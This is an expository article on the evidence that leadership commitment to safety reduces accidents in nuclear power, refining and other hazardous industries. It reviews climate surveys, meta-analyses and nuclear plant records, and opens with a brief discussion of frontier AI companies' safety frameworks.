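# Leadership commitment and safety outcomes in high-hazard industries

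## What leadership commitment to safety means

Leadership commitment to safety is what the people who run an organisation do to put safety ahead of output, cost or speed. It shows in their decisions, their spending and how they use their time and attention. Safety researchers and accident investigators have argued for decades that this commitment matters a great deal, and that safer organisations have leaders who care about safety. The claim developed in nuclear power, oil refining, aviation and other industries where a single failure can kill many people. The evidence for it comes from worker surveys, operating records, trials, company data and inquiries into disasters.

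The same claim now extends to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, covering risk culture among other subjects. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers risk culture, and its examples of a healthy one include "setting the tone from the top", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. *Frontier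 AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors judge whether a company has the right policies and whether its culture leads people to look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies hedge on their largest decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. If the written rules leave that much discretion, a lot depends on who is deciding, which is why the argument focuses on top leaders. This reasoning leads to a stronger version of the claim, that an AI company will be safer if its chief executive sincerely believes the technology is dangerous.

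### Belief, commitment and perception

"Caring about safety" can refer to executive belief, leadership commitment or perceived management commitment, and these do not always match. Executive belief is what a top executive thinks about how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, which nobody else can observe directly. Leadership commitment is conduct. A chief executive may cut the maintenance budget in a poor year despite worrying about explosions, or spend heavily on preventing them only because a regulator insists. Perceived management commitment is the rating workers give when a survey asks how much management values safety, and it may be too high or too low.

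*Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the US nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), gives a fairly concrete list of what committed leaders do. They provide enough people, equipment and procedures, visit the working areas of the plant and correct deviations promptly, and tie rewards and sanctions to safety. They also back conservative decisions. Under INPO's rule, people must show that an action is safe before they proceed, and nobody has to show that it is unsafe in order to stop it. An outsider could check most of this without knowing what any leader privately thinks.

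Almost every manager supports safety when it doesn't conflict with other goals. Leaders' conduct therefore reveals most about their commitment when they are under production pressure, the pressure to favour output, schedule or cost over precaution.

### Safety climate and safety culture

Safety climate means workers' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, as measured by surveys. The idea dates from 1980, when Dov Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire and tested it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, which is necessary for a company's average score to represent their views. Safety inspectors also judged safety programmes to be more effective in companies with a better climate. The two dimensions that most influenced the level of climate were workers' perceptions of management's attitudes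 to safety and their perceptions of how relevant safety was to production.

Management was therefore central to the concept from the start, but the study is weak evidence for the leadership claim. It covered only twenty organisations, and Zohar relied on inspectors' opinions of their safety programmes rather than accident counts. A visible programme might impress both inspectors and workers whether or not it prevented injuries.

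The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gathered more than 500 experts in Vienna to hear Soviet specialists explain the accident. The IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group then concluded in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) that the root cause lay in the "human element" and that formal procedures needed a "nuclear safety culture" to go with them.

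People now use the term in arguments about chief executives, but none of the group's requests concerned the boardroom. The group wanted better training, audits from inside and outside the utility to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among all personnel that any departure from procedure could affect safety. It also wanted a senior member of the plant's operations staff to have complete authority over plant safety.

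The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), written by an advisory group chiefly for senior management, defined safety culture, a term that had lacked a definition, as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that plant safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The group divided this into a framework, for which management is responsible, and how staff respond to it. Management's part includes a policy that places safety above production and schedule, enough money and experienced staff, and internal safety units that report to senior managers. The group expected some resistance, or at least complacency ("All will say: 'But this is what we do already'"), so it added an appendix of questions with which organisations could examine themselves.

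In current use, safety culture means an organisation's shared assumptions, values and habits concerning safety. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, treat safety climate as a snapshot of that deeper culture, which workers can report because it concerns things they see every day. They also point out that researchers often confuse the two, and that many studies of "safety culture" in fact use climate questionnaires.

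These definitions make it hard to test the claim that leadership commitment improves safety. INPO defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result from a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to emphasise safety over competing goals. A good safety culture therefore requires committed leaders by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Measures of safety climate have a milder form of this problem. Griffin and Curcuruto name perceived management commitment as one of the core themes of climate questionnaires, alongside safety procedures and training. If a high climate score goes with fewer injuries, a single overall score cannot show whether the link is due to workers' views of management or their views of training. The claim can be tested only against outcomes that are not part of the definition, such as injuries, leaks and deaths.

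*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, cautions against treating culture as a part that a company can install. Culture affects which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but someone still has to carry out those actions, such as inspecting a valve.

### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety is the prevention of injuries that mostly affect one worker at a time, such as a wrist broken in a slip on a staircase. Process safety is the prevention of releases, fires, explosions and other failures of a hazardous system that can kill many people. One such failure is an explosion of flammable vapour that has leaked from a corroded pipe. The distinction is central to the findings of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which the oil company BP set up after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed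 15 people in 2005.

Preventing explosions takes different work from preventing ordinary injuries. Handrails, decent boots and driving rules reduce ordinary injuries. Preventing explosions depends on plant design, equipment inspection and maintenance, working alarms and careful review of every change to the process. If a refinery halved its falls in a year, its injury rate would look excellent even if nobody had tested the relief valves. Ordinary injuries are far more common than explosions and make up nearly all of any injury count, so the count can stay the same while the risk of a disaster grows.

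The panel found that BP had improved personal safety and had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave the company false confidence.

This matters because many studies of leadership and safety use injuries as their outcome. The frontier AI harms that concern Stelling and colleagues, such as AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous systems, look much more like the explosion than the fall. Good evidence that committed managers prevent falls would be a weak guide to whether they prevent these harms.

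### From an executive's belief to an accident

A senior leader's belief about safety can prevent an accident on the front line only by influencing several people in between. The table lists the stages of this process, using a refinery as an example, and the kinds of evidence that can show what happens at each stage.

| Stage | Example | Evidence that observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive belief | The chief executive thinks a major explosion is a real possibility | Inquiries, through testimony and internal documents |
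| Decisions on money, staff and schedule | The company pays for more inspections and accepts the lost output | Company data, inquiries |
| Middle managers' conduct | A supervisor stops a job that is already running late | Trials, inquiries |
| Workers' perceptions | The crew concludes that management means what it says | Surveys |
| Workers' behaviour and the state of equipment | An operator reports a faulty alarm and a technician repairs it | Operating records, trials, some surveys |
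| Accidents | The leak never happens | Injury and accident counts, inquiries |

Surveys start at the fourth row. They can show that workers who think well of management have fewer accidents, but not whether management deserved that opinion or what the chief executive believed. Company data can connect spending with injuries but tend to leave out the people in between. Trials are the only evidence here in which researchers change what leaders do and then observe the results. Inquiries can in principle follow the whole chain, but investigators study organisations that have already had a disaster and seldom look as hard at those that have not. The framework scores from Stelling and colleagues belong near the second row because they record promises about decisions. The researchers caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do.

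The role of the managers and supervisors between executives and workers is easy to overlook. Zohar and Luria (2005) found that a company's safety climate affects workers' behaviour through the safety climate of their work group. Supervisors have discretion in how they carry out company policy, so two crews can put the same policy into practice quite differently. More senior managers have discretion too. The BP panel found that the company left a great deal to its refinery managers without making clear what it expected of them on process safety.

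*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), a study of US nuclear plants, describes a model of how employees' perceptions lead to accidents. In this model, employees learn from those around them whether following procedure is normal or shortcuts are acceptable, and they act accordingly. Each unsafe act then makes a hole in one of the plant's layers of defence, and more holes make a serious event more likely.

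Executives' decisions can affect safety without changing what workers think. If executives postpone replacing a pipe, it corrodes at the same rate whatever the crew thinks of management. Surveys are poorly suited to detecting this kind of effect, which may be the most important one for process safety.

### Correlation, timing and rare disasters

Most of the survey evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Zero means no linear relation, and a negative value means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the share of variance the two measures have in common. Morrow and colleagues cite earlier reviews that put the correlation between safety culture scores and accidents or injuries between -0.22 and -0.39, or about 5 to 15% of shared variance.

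If each stage in a chain affects only the next, and the relations are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations at each step, so it shrinks as steps are added. Suppose each of the five steps from executive belief to accidents had a correlation of 0.7 in size, which would be very strong for this field. The correlation between belief and accidents would then be about 0.17 in size (0.7 to the fifth power), and belief would share less than 3% of its variance with accidents. This is only a rough guide, because the real chain has side routes. Still, a weak overall correlation would not show that executives' beliefs are unimportant, and a strong correlation at one step is little evidence of a strong one overall.

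A correlation between climate and injuries also does not show which causes the other. A good climate may prevent injuries, but injuries may also worsen the climate, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to rate management lower. This is the main weakness of a retrospective study, which compares climate with injuries that have already happened. A prospective study measures climate first and counts injuries afterwards, so those injuries cannot have affected the survey answers. Other explanations remain possible, however, because something like new equipment may keep a plant's workers content and its accidents few, year after year. Morrow and colleagues compared their survey with plant performance in the same period and again a year later.

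Disasters pose a harder problem because they are so rare. Sixty plants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident every year, would together have about one every seventeen years, which is too few to compare well-led plants with badly led ones. A clean record is also weak evidence that a single plant is safe. A plant with a yearly risk of one in a hundred, ten times that of the plants above, would still have about a 90% chance of going a decade without a serious accident.

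Because major accidents are rare, researchers count more frequent events and hope that they have the same causes. They usually count injuries, but these mostly reflect personal safety. Nuclear researchers can do better, because plants and regulators record unplanned reactor shutdowns (scrams), inspection findings and safety concerns reported by employees, which at least involve the hazardous system itself. Morrow and colleagues concede that such measures can worsen for many reasons other than a decline in safety culture. The measures can also improve for bad reasons. At Chernobyl, the operators disabled automatic shutdown signals so that a shutdown would not interrupt their test. A plant that did this routinely would report fewer unplanned shutdowns than other plants.

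## Surveys of workers and the injuries that follow

Much of the statistical evidence on leadership and safety comes from surveys of workers. Workplaces whose managers are rated higher tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the managers.

### How researchers build a climate survey

Zohar and Luria, for example, gave a questionnaire to 3,952 production workers in 36 factories. Workers filled it in anonymously during working hours, and the researchers kept managers from finding out who had taken part. Each of the 16 items completes a sentence that begins "Top management in this plant", and workers rate it from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The items include "Quickly corrects any safety hazard (even if it's costly)" and "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule". Others cover whether management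 considers safety when it sets production speed, takes people's safety behaviour into account in promotions, and gives safety staff the power they need. A companion set of 16 items covers the worker's direct supervisor.

These items cover leadership commitment as workers see it. Several are about trade-offs between safety and cost or schedule, and none is about what leaders believe. A machine operator can easily judge some of them, such as whether a reported hazard gets fixed, but others are harder to judge. For example, few operators know how the company decides promotions, so their answers to that item probably reflect their general opinion of management.

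Zohar and Luria began with 27 items, which fell into three themes: monitoring, learning and public declarations about safety. The themes correlated with one another at more than 0.80, so the researchers shortened the list and treated it as a single measure of management's commitment. The high correlations fit the suspicion that workers who like their managers give them high ratings on every item, but commitment may instead be a real trait of a management team that shows in everything it does.

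To score a site, researchers average each worker's answers and then average the workers. A three-person crew whose members average 4.2, 3.8 and 2.5 scores 3.5. Researchers also calculate an index of agreement, which compares the spread of answers within a group with the spread that random answers would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1, and researchers often want at least 0.70 before they treat the average as a shared view. The median across the 36 plants was 0.84 and the lowest value was 0.56. Zohar and Luria warn that the index can exaggerate agreement, because people tend to use only part of the scale. Workers in the same plant still differed a good deal, and differences between plants accounted for only about 22% of the variation in answers.

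Averaging workers' climate ratings also makes their correlation with injuries larger. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of -0.14 between individual workers' ratings and injuries, but -0.39 when the unit was a group or a whole organisation. A shared climate may have more influence than one person's opinion, but much of the difference could be statistical, because individual quirks cancel out in an average and a group has more injuries to count than a single worker does. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that climate matters nearly three times as much as the smaller one suggests.

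There is some evidence that workers judge their managers accurately. A senior safety inspector audited the plants in Zohar and Luria's study for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances, whose control depends on top management's decisions. The plants' climate scores correlated 0.46 with the inspector's scores. Workers' ratings therefore contain information about how management runs a plant, although they share only about a fifth of their variance with the audit. Managers may rate themselves more generously. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (2025) reports that managers and supervisors in Tanzanian steelworks gave higher climate scores than workers did.

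### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. In this field, researchers usually also adjust the correlations upward, because imprecise questionnaires make links look weaker than they are. *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (Clarke, 2006) reports a correlation of -0.22 between safety climate and injuries, which was not statistically significant.

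Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies and looked at the parts of safety climate separately. Perceived management commitment correlated -0.21 with injuries among individuals (7 samples, 3,222 workers) and -0.36 among groups (3 samples, 80 groups). Practices in selecting, training and rewarding staff had a stronger correlation among groups, at -0.46. Work pressure, which includes production pressure and pressure to take shortcuts, had a group correlation of 0.33. It is nearly the opposite of commitment, so the two results support each other. Each group figure comes from three samples, so the ranking could easily change with a few more studies.

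Only 12 of the 90 studies were longitudinal, following workplaces over time. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore sorted studies by whether the survey or the injuries came first, and left out any in which the order was unclear. The table shows their main results for groups and sites. The credibility interval is the range that should contain 95% of the true correlations in different workplaces. If it includes zero, the link may well disappear or reverse in some workplaces.

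| What came first, and what followed | Effect sizes | Groups or sites | Correlation | 95% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall climate, then injuries | 11 | 448 | -0.24 | -0.65 to 0.18 |
| Overall climate, then officially reportable injuries only | 2 | 50 | -0.08 | none given |
| Perceived management commitment, then injuries | 10 | 431 | -0.30 | -0.41 to -0.18 |
| Perceived management safety practices, then injuries | 6 | 195 | -0.09 | -0.69 to 0.52 |
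| Injuries, then overall climate | 10 | 251 | -0.29 | -0.66 to 0.08 |
| Injuries, then perceived management commitment | 6 | 120 | -0.22 | -0.56 to 0.11 |

The third row is the best survey evidence for the leadership claim. Perceived management commitment had a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only dimension of safety climate whose credibility interval excluded zero. Workers' willingness to report safety problems had the same correlation, but that figure comes from only three effect sizes and has no reported interval. Better ratings of safety procedures and safety communication were followed by slightly more injuries.

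In the fourth row, ratings of management's safety practices barely predicted injuries, although practices sound closer than "commitment" to what managers actually do. Results for practices varied so widely between studies that the average may mean nothing. Beus and colleagues also sorted the dimensions mainly by the original researchers' labels, so the line between commitment and practices may be blurred. Still, anyone who reads the -0.30 as proof that managers' conduct prevents injuries has to explain why the more concrete ratings are much weaker predictors.

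Officially reportable injuries, in the second row, are those that meet the US government's criteria, such as a death, days off work or treatment beyond first aid. Their correlation with earlier safety climate was -0.08. This estimate rests on two effect sizes and 50 units, which is close to no evidence, and the true correlation could be as strong as the others. When studies also counted minor injuries, the correlation was -0.26. The evidence is therefore most plentiful for minor injuries, such as cuts and bruises, and becomes scarcer as injuries become more serious.

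### What a correlation of -0.30 looks like

Take 200 sites and rank them by perceived management commitment, so that 100 are below the median and 100 above it. Assume that commitment and injuries follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means that each has a bell curve and the relation between them is linear. With a correlation of -0.30, the share of low-commitment sites that have above-median injuries is

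1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π.

The arcsine of 0.30 is about 0.305 radians. Dividing it by π and adding one half gives 0.597. So about 60 of the 100 low-commitment sites have above-median injuries, compared with about 40 of the 100 high-commitment sites. If commitment and injuries were unrelated, both figures would be 50.

Someone who used the survey to guess which sites were in the worse half for injuries would be right about 60% of the time. The figure is 58% for overall climate and 53% for officially reportable injuries. The correlation of 0.30 behind the 60% figure means that the survey and injury counts share 9% of their variance. The other 91% goes with everything else that affects injury counts, including luck.

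The figure of -0.30 includes the upward adjustment for imprecise questionnaires. Without it, the average was -0.27, which gives 59 against 41. The comparison is also approximate because injury counts don't follow a bell curve, as many small groups report no injuries in a given year.

The calculation describes sites as they are, so it cannot show what would happen to a low-commitment site if its managers improved. If companies could achieve a difference of 60 to 40 by changing how their managers behave, it would prevent many injuries across an industry.

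### Rival explanations

Safety climate could correlate with better outcomes for several reasons other than causing them. Griffin and Curcuruto, however, treat the causal link as largely settled, writing that research has shown that safety climate improves outcomes in healthcare, manufacturing, mining, transport and energy production.

Workers evidently lower their ratings of management after colleagues get hurt. In Beus and colleagues' data, past injuries had a correlation of -0.29 with later safety climate, slightly stronger than the -0.24 between climate and later injuries. They call the difference very small, and it is well within the margin of error. For officially reportable injuries the gap was wider, at -0.39 from injuries to later climate and -0.08 from climate to later injuries, but these figures are based on few studies.

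Researchers continue to run retrospective studies despite this problem. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (2024) covered 17,627 people in 275 US fire departments. Each one-unit rise in the average rating of management commitment was associated with 2% lower odds that a person had reported an injury in the past 12 months. The large sample does not make up for the fact that the injuries came before the ratings.

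The evidence on timing supports the usual reading more strongly for perceived management commitment, which had a correlation of -0.30 with later injuries and only -0.22 with past injuries. Clarke also found a stronger correlation in prospective studies (-0.33) than in retrospective ones (-0.22), but this comparison is hard to interpret because it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. Beus and colleagues found 32 effect sizes for individuals in retrospective studies and only one prospective study of individuals. Correlations are weaker for individuals than for groups, so mixing the two could make retrospective studies look weaker for reasons unrelated to timing.

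Even in a prospective study, a lasting hazard such as old machinery can cause both low survey ratings and later injuries, so researchers have to control for earlier injuries or the hazards themselves.

Many surveys also ask how risky the work is. Beus and colleagues regard this as a mistake, since firefighting and offshore drilling are dangerous under any management. Workers in dangerous jobs will give worse answers to such items and have more injuries, which creates a correlation unrelated to leadership. Four specialists rated 29 questionnaires for content that did not belong to safety climate. In studies that compared answers with past injuries, questionnaires with more of this content showed stronger links with injuries. Among groups, the risk items alone correlated -0.47 with past injuries, though this figure comes from only 28 units.

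This problem does little to explain the -0.30, because on average only 4% of questionnaire items in the prospective studies were off the subject, compared with 28% in the retrospective studies of groups. Dangerous work could still distort the result if the people who do it think less of their managers, regardless of which items the questionnaire includes.

Ordinary good management may also contribute. A company that pays for thorough training may get better ratings and have fewer injuries, mostly because of the training. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 157 studies, found that safety training has a large effect on what trainees learn. This explanation is consistent with the leadership claim, because spending on training is one form of leadership commitment. But if it is right, a company could not get the benefit simply by persuading workers that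 management cares.

Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or the loss of a bonus. Underreporting could make the measured link between leadership and injuries weaker or stronger than the true one. If workers hide injuries from managers they distrust, badly led sites will look safer than they are, and the measured link will be too weak. But a manager who offers a bonus for every month without an injury may look very committed and also discourage people from reporting, which would make the measured link too strong.

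Christian and colleagues checked whether a worker's good or bad mood might colour answers about both managers and injuries on the same form, and found no sign of this for injuries. Among individuals, climate correlated -0.20 with medical and official records and -0.13 with injuries that workers reported themselves. Among groups, the correlations were -0.42 and -0.21. The group comparison is weak because only two samples used self-reports, but neither comparison suggests that using one form for both produces the link between climate and injuries.

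### Studies that followed workplaces forward

Zohar (2000), *A group-level model of safety climate*, is one of the better tests because it meets several of these objections. Zohar surveyed 53 work groups in a single manufacturing company, then used records rather than the questionnaire to count minor injuries over the next five months. The study included only injuries that needed medical attention and depended on how people behaved. Groups with a better safety climate had fewer of these injuries, even after Zohar accounted for group and individual risk factors.

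All 53 groups had the same top management, so differences between executives cannot explain the result. The survey questions were about supervisors, who did differ between groups.

Neal and Griffin (2006), in *A study of the lagged relationships among safety climate, safety motivation, safety behavior, and accidents*, followed staff at an Australian hospital with two surveys and five years of accident records. A better safety climate in a work group predicted a later rise in its members' motivation to work safely. More motivated people later reported safer behaviour, and groups whose behaviour improved had fewer accidents afterwards. However, safety climate did not directly predict the next year's accidents.

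One would expect that pattern if climate works through a series of imperfect steps, but also if climate makes people feel more motivated and has no effect on accidents. A small study of rare events cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well the longer researchers went on counting them, and the length of this period accounted for 39% of the variation among the 11 effect sizes. A link that came only from a permanent feature of a site, such as the nature of its work, should not weaken in this way, so the finding is slight evidence that climate itself matters. It also makes these surveys less useful for predicting disasters, because the average follow-up was only about nine months and a pipe may corrode for many years before it bursts.

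### Why ratings track behaviour better than injuries

Climate ratings correlate much more strongly with how safely people say they work than with how often they get hurt. In Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis, climate and management commitment correlated at 0.40 to 0.59 with measures of safety behaviour. The links were strongest for voluntary acts, such as helping a colleague to work safely or raising a concern, and weaker for following the rules. Articles on safety leadership often quote figures of this size, so it matters that these describe behaviour, not injuries.

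Part of the explanation is that the same people usually supply both answers. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (Mazzetti, Valente et al., 2020) surveyed 278 Italian construction workers at the start and end of a 16-hour safety course. Workers who described a better safety climate at the start were more likely to report safe behaviour at the end. The researchers surveyed them twice to reduce the risk that one set of answers would influence the other, but both sets still came from the same workers, who reported their behaviour just after being taught how they ought to behave.

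Independent observers from Zohar and Luria's team visited each work group seven times at random moments in the three months after their survey and recorded the percentage of safe behaviour. This percentage correlated 0.38 with the group's climate, compared with the 0.49 that Christian and colleagues found among individuals, where 30 of the 31 samples relied on self-reports. Among groups, Christian and colleagues found a higher correlation with observations and records (0.69) than with self-reports (0.59), but only three studies used observers or records. An estimate of 0.4 therefore seems better supported than 0.6.

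Behaviour is also closer to climate in the causal chain than accidents are. Christian and colleagues estimated the correlation between safety behaviour and accidents at -0.31. If climate affected accidents only through behaviour, the correlation between climate and accidents should be about 0.49 times -0.31, or -0.15. They found -0.14 among individuals. The match is close, but it may be partly luck, since the estimate of -0.31 rests on only six samples. It also fits any other account in which behaviour links climate and accidents. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, found statistical links between climate and actual behaviour but concluded that the path from climate through behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than commonly assumed.

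The last reason is that injuries are rare and depend heavily on chance. Suppose one crew averages an injury every two years and a second crew, which is twice as dangerous, averages one every year. If injuries happen independently and at random, the second crew will still report no more injuries than the first in about 53% of years. A researcher with one year of records would see little difference between the crews, while an observer with a checklist might see it in a week. Some of the gap between the behaviour figures and the injury figures is therefore noise in the injury counts, and a weak correlation with injuries does not mean that the effect on risk is equally weak.

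But behaviour is only a partial substitute. Most checklists record items such as protective equipment, housekeeping and the handling of machines and materials, which matter for personal safety but give little indication of whether a relief valve will open.

### Which managers the workers are rating

*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a larger and more recent study, pooled 194 samples with 104,364 people to compare how five kinds of leadership relate to safety. Three were constructive: task-oriented (setting out the work and checking it), relational (supporting the people who do it) and change-oriented (inspiring people with a vision). The other two were passive and destructive leadership.

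Task-oriented leadership contributed most to safety, followed by relational leadership. Researchers have studied change-oriented leadership most, but it was not the largest contributor to any of the seven safety measures. An article from the Haskayne School of Business (2022), where the team worked, suggests that the ambiguity of change may interfere with safe behaviour. A leader who sets clear standards and checks that people follow them may therefore do more for safety than one who speaks movingly about it.

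Lyubykh and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results go unpublished. This would make the pooled averages too high. They found evidence that shared survey methods affected the results, which is a reason to be cautious about Christian and colleagues' reassuring check on self-reports. Both findings can be right, because Lyubykh and colleagues' analysis covers more safety measures than injuries alone.

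Most of this research concerns managers whom workers can see. In the US fire departments, a one-unit rise in ratings of supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of a past injury, compared with 2% for management commitment. Zohar and Luria asked about top management "in this plant", and their plants were small or medium-sized. That may mean the owner in a company with one factory, but in a company the size of BP it means a refinery manager several levels below the chief executive. Most workers there have never met the chief executive and would have to infer the chief executive's decisions about money from the state of the equipment.

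## Surveys set against operating records in nuclear plants and offshore

A few researchers have compared workers' surveys with records of the hazardous system, such as reactor shutdowns, corrosion, gas leaks and fires. These studies are the most relevant to disasters because they cover the kinds of failure that lead to them. Frequent gas leaks put an oil platform in danger, for example, because any of them could ignite. The outcomes also come from company or regulators' files, so a worker's mood on the day of the survey cannot affect them.

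### The survey of US nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues carried out the broadest study in nuclear power. Two of them worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and one for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so they had access to both regulatory and industry records. The survey they used went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site in the summer of 2010 and yielded 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of operating US sites.

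The final survey had 60 statements in nine groups. The largest group, with 20 statements, concerned management commitment. One stated that people at the station "are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues". The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with the site's records for 2010 and 2011.

The table shows the correlations between perceived management commitment and eight of their eleven measures. The other three derive from the inspection findings in the second row. Higher values are worse on every measure, so a negative correlation means that plants whose managers were seen as more committed tended to do better. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

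| Record | What it measures | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Emergency reactor shutdowns that nobody had scheduled, per 7,000 hours of operation | -0.34* | -0.25 |
| Inspection findings | Deficiencies that inspectors traced to a broader weakness, such as failure to fix known problems | -0.44* | -0.21 |
| Allegations | Safety complaints that staff and contractors took to the regulator | -0.24 | -0.38* |
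| Regulatory oversight | How closely the regulator was supervising the plant, from 1 to 5 | -0.20 | -0.29* |
| Chemistry index | Impurities and corrosion products in the plant's systems | -0.27* | -0.45* |
| Human error rate | Harmful events due to human error, per month | -0.38* | -0.19 |
| Forced losses | Share of power production lost to unplanned events | -0.11 | -0.28* |
| Industrial accident rate | Accidents that led to lost or restricted working days or to death, per 200,000 hours worked | -0.01 | -0.23 |

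Every correlation is in the expected direction, and most are about as strong as the averages from the injury studies. The correlations with scrams and inspection findings were weaker in 2011 and no longer significant, but this is not strong evidence that the survey fails to predict later performance. With only 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 in size to be significant, and the 2011 figure for scrams is almost exactly that size. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.47 to zero, so the true link could be as strong as the one in 2010 or almost absent. Five of the eight measures had stronger correlations in the second year than in the first.

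The chemistry result is perhaps the most interesting, because it is a physical measurement related to corrosion and its correlation of -0.45 with the previous year's ratings is the strongest in the 2011 column. Morrow and colleagues suggest that impurities may indicate a lack of care in running the plant. Staff could notice such neglect and give management lower ratings for it long before anything failed.

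None of this shows that commitment caused the better records. The researchers did not adjust the 2011 figures for how each plant had performed in 2010. If a plant ran badly in both years and its staff knew it, their low ratings would predict the second bad year even if commitment had no effect on it. The survey also took place in the middle of 2010, so some of that year's shutdowns and findings came before it.

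### Why the injury rate stands apart

In 2010, management commitment had almost no correlation with the industrial accident rate (-0.01) but was clearly linked to scrams and inspection findings. Anyone judging the plants by injuries that year would have learned nothing about how staff rated management, and could have missed a weakness visible in the reactor records. This fits the BP panel's conclusion that a good injury rate is no assurance of process safety.

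Morrow and colleagues infer that the accident rate is less relevant to safety culture than their other measures are. That may be right, but chance could also explain much of the result. The average rate was 0.10 accidents per 200,000 hours. At that rate, a site with 1,000 people working 2,000 hours each would have about one accident a year, and more than a third of such sites would report none in a given year by chance alone. In 2011 the correlation was -0.23, which is not significant but is similar to several others in the table. Two other parts of the survey, on conservative decision-making and on questioning attitude, correlated significantly with the 2011 accident rate (-0.28 and -0.33). The study shows that injuries are a poor gauge of process safety, either because they have different causes or because there are too few of them to be a useful measure, but it doesn't show that they are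 unrelated to leadership.

### Whether commitment can be isolated

The management commitment score had a correlation of 0.98 with the score for the whole survey, partly because commitment supplied a third of the statements. But it also had a correlation of 0.93 with decision-making and 0.83 with questioning attitude, which are separate groups of statements. Plants with well-rated managers had good ratings on nearly everything, so the commitment score could be read largely as a measure of general opinion of the plant.

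The researchers tried to separate the parts with regressions, which estimate how each part relates to an outcome when the others stay the same. They ran 22, one for each measure in each year. Management commitment was not significant at the usual 5% level in any of them, and in seven, better-rated management went with a worse record. Questioning attitude, which covers whether staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect nuclear safety, was significant most often. It was significant for allegations in both years and for inspection findings in 2010.

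The nine scores move together so closely that a regression can give them erratic weights, so these results don't show that a questioning attitude matters and management doesn't. In the regressions for allegations, for instance, plants that scored better on putting safety before production had significantly *more* complaints, other scores being equal, which is hard to believe as a real effect. And if committed managers make plants safer by encouraging people to report problems, holding questioning attitude constant removes the effect that the regression is meant to measure.

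The group of statements on putting safety before production comes nearest to what leadership commitment means. On its own, it had correlations of only -0.23 and -0.21 with scrams, neither of them significant. The broader commitment score had somewhat stronger correlations, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

Morrow and colleagues report 220 correlations between survey scores and plant records. If the scores and records were unrelated, about 11 correlations would still be significant at the 5% level. More than 90 were, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could easily explain any single correlation. A few extreme plants may also have affected the results. One site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six.

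Some of the outcomes are partly matters of opinion. When an NRC inspector finds, say, a technician working without an approved order, the inspector decides whether to attribute it to a wider weakness, using categories that the NRC regards as related to safety culture. An inspector who already thinks badly of a plant may be more likely to do so. The correlation of -0.44 may therefore partly reflect agreement between inspectors and staff about the plant's culture. Allegations have a similar problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), an earlier study for the NRC, used them to represent the working environment, which is part of culture and not a result of it. Scrams and water chemistry are better evidence because they depend much less on judgement.

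### Earlier doubts about the nuclear evidence

In *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art*, Sorensen (2002) reviewed the research for the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety and called statistical evidence linking safety culture to safe operation "surprisingly rare", especially in nuclear power. In Sorensen's view, the IAEA's advisory group had simply assumed the link, and many others had assumed that a plant with few accidents must have a good culture. He also raised the possibility that other features of an organisation do more for safety.

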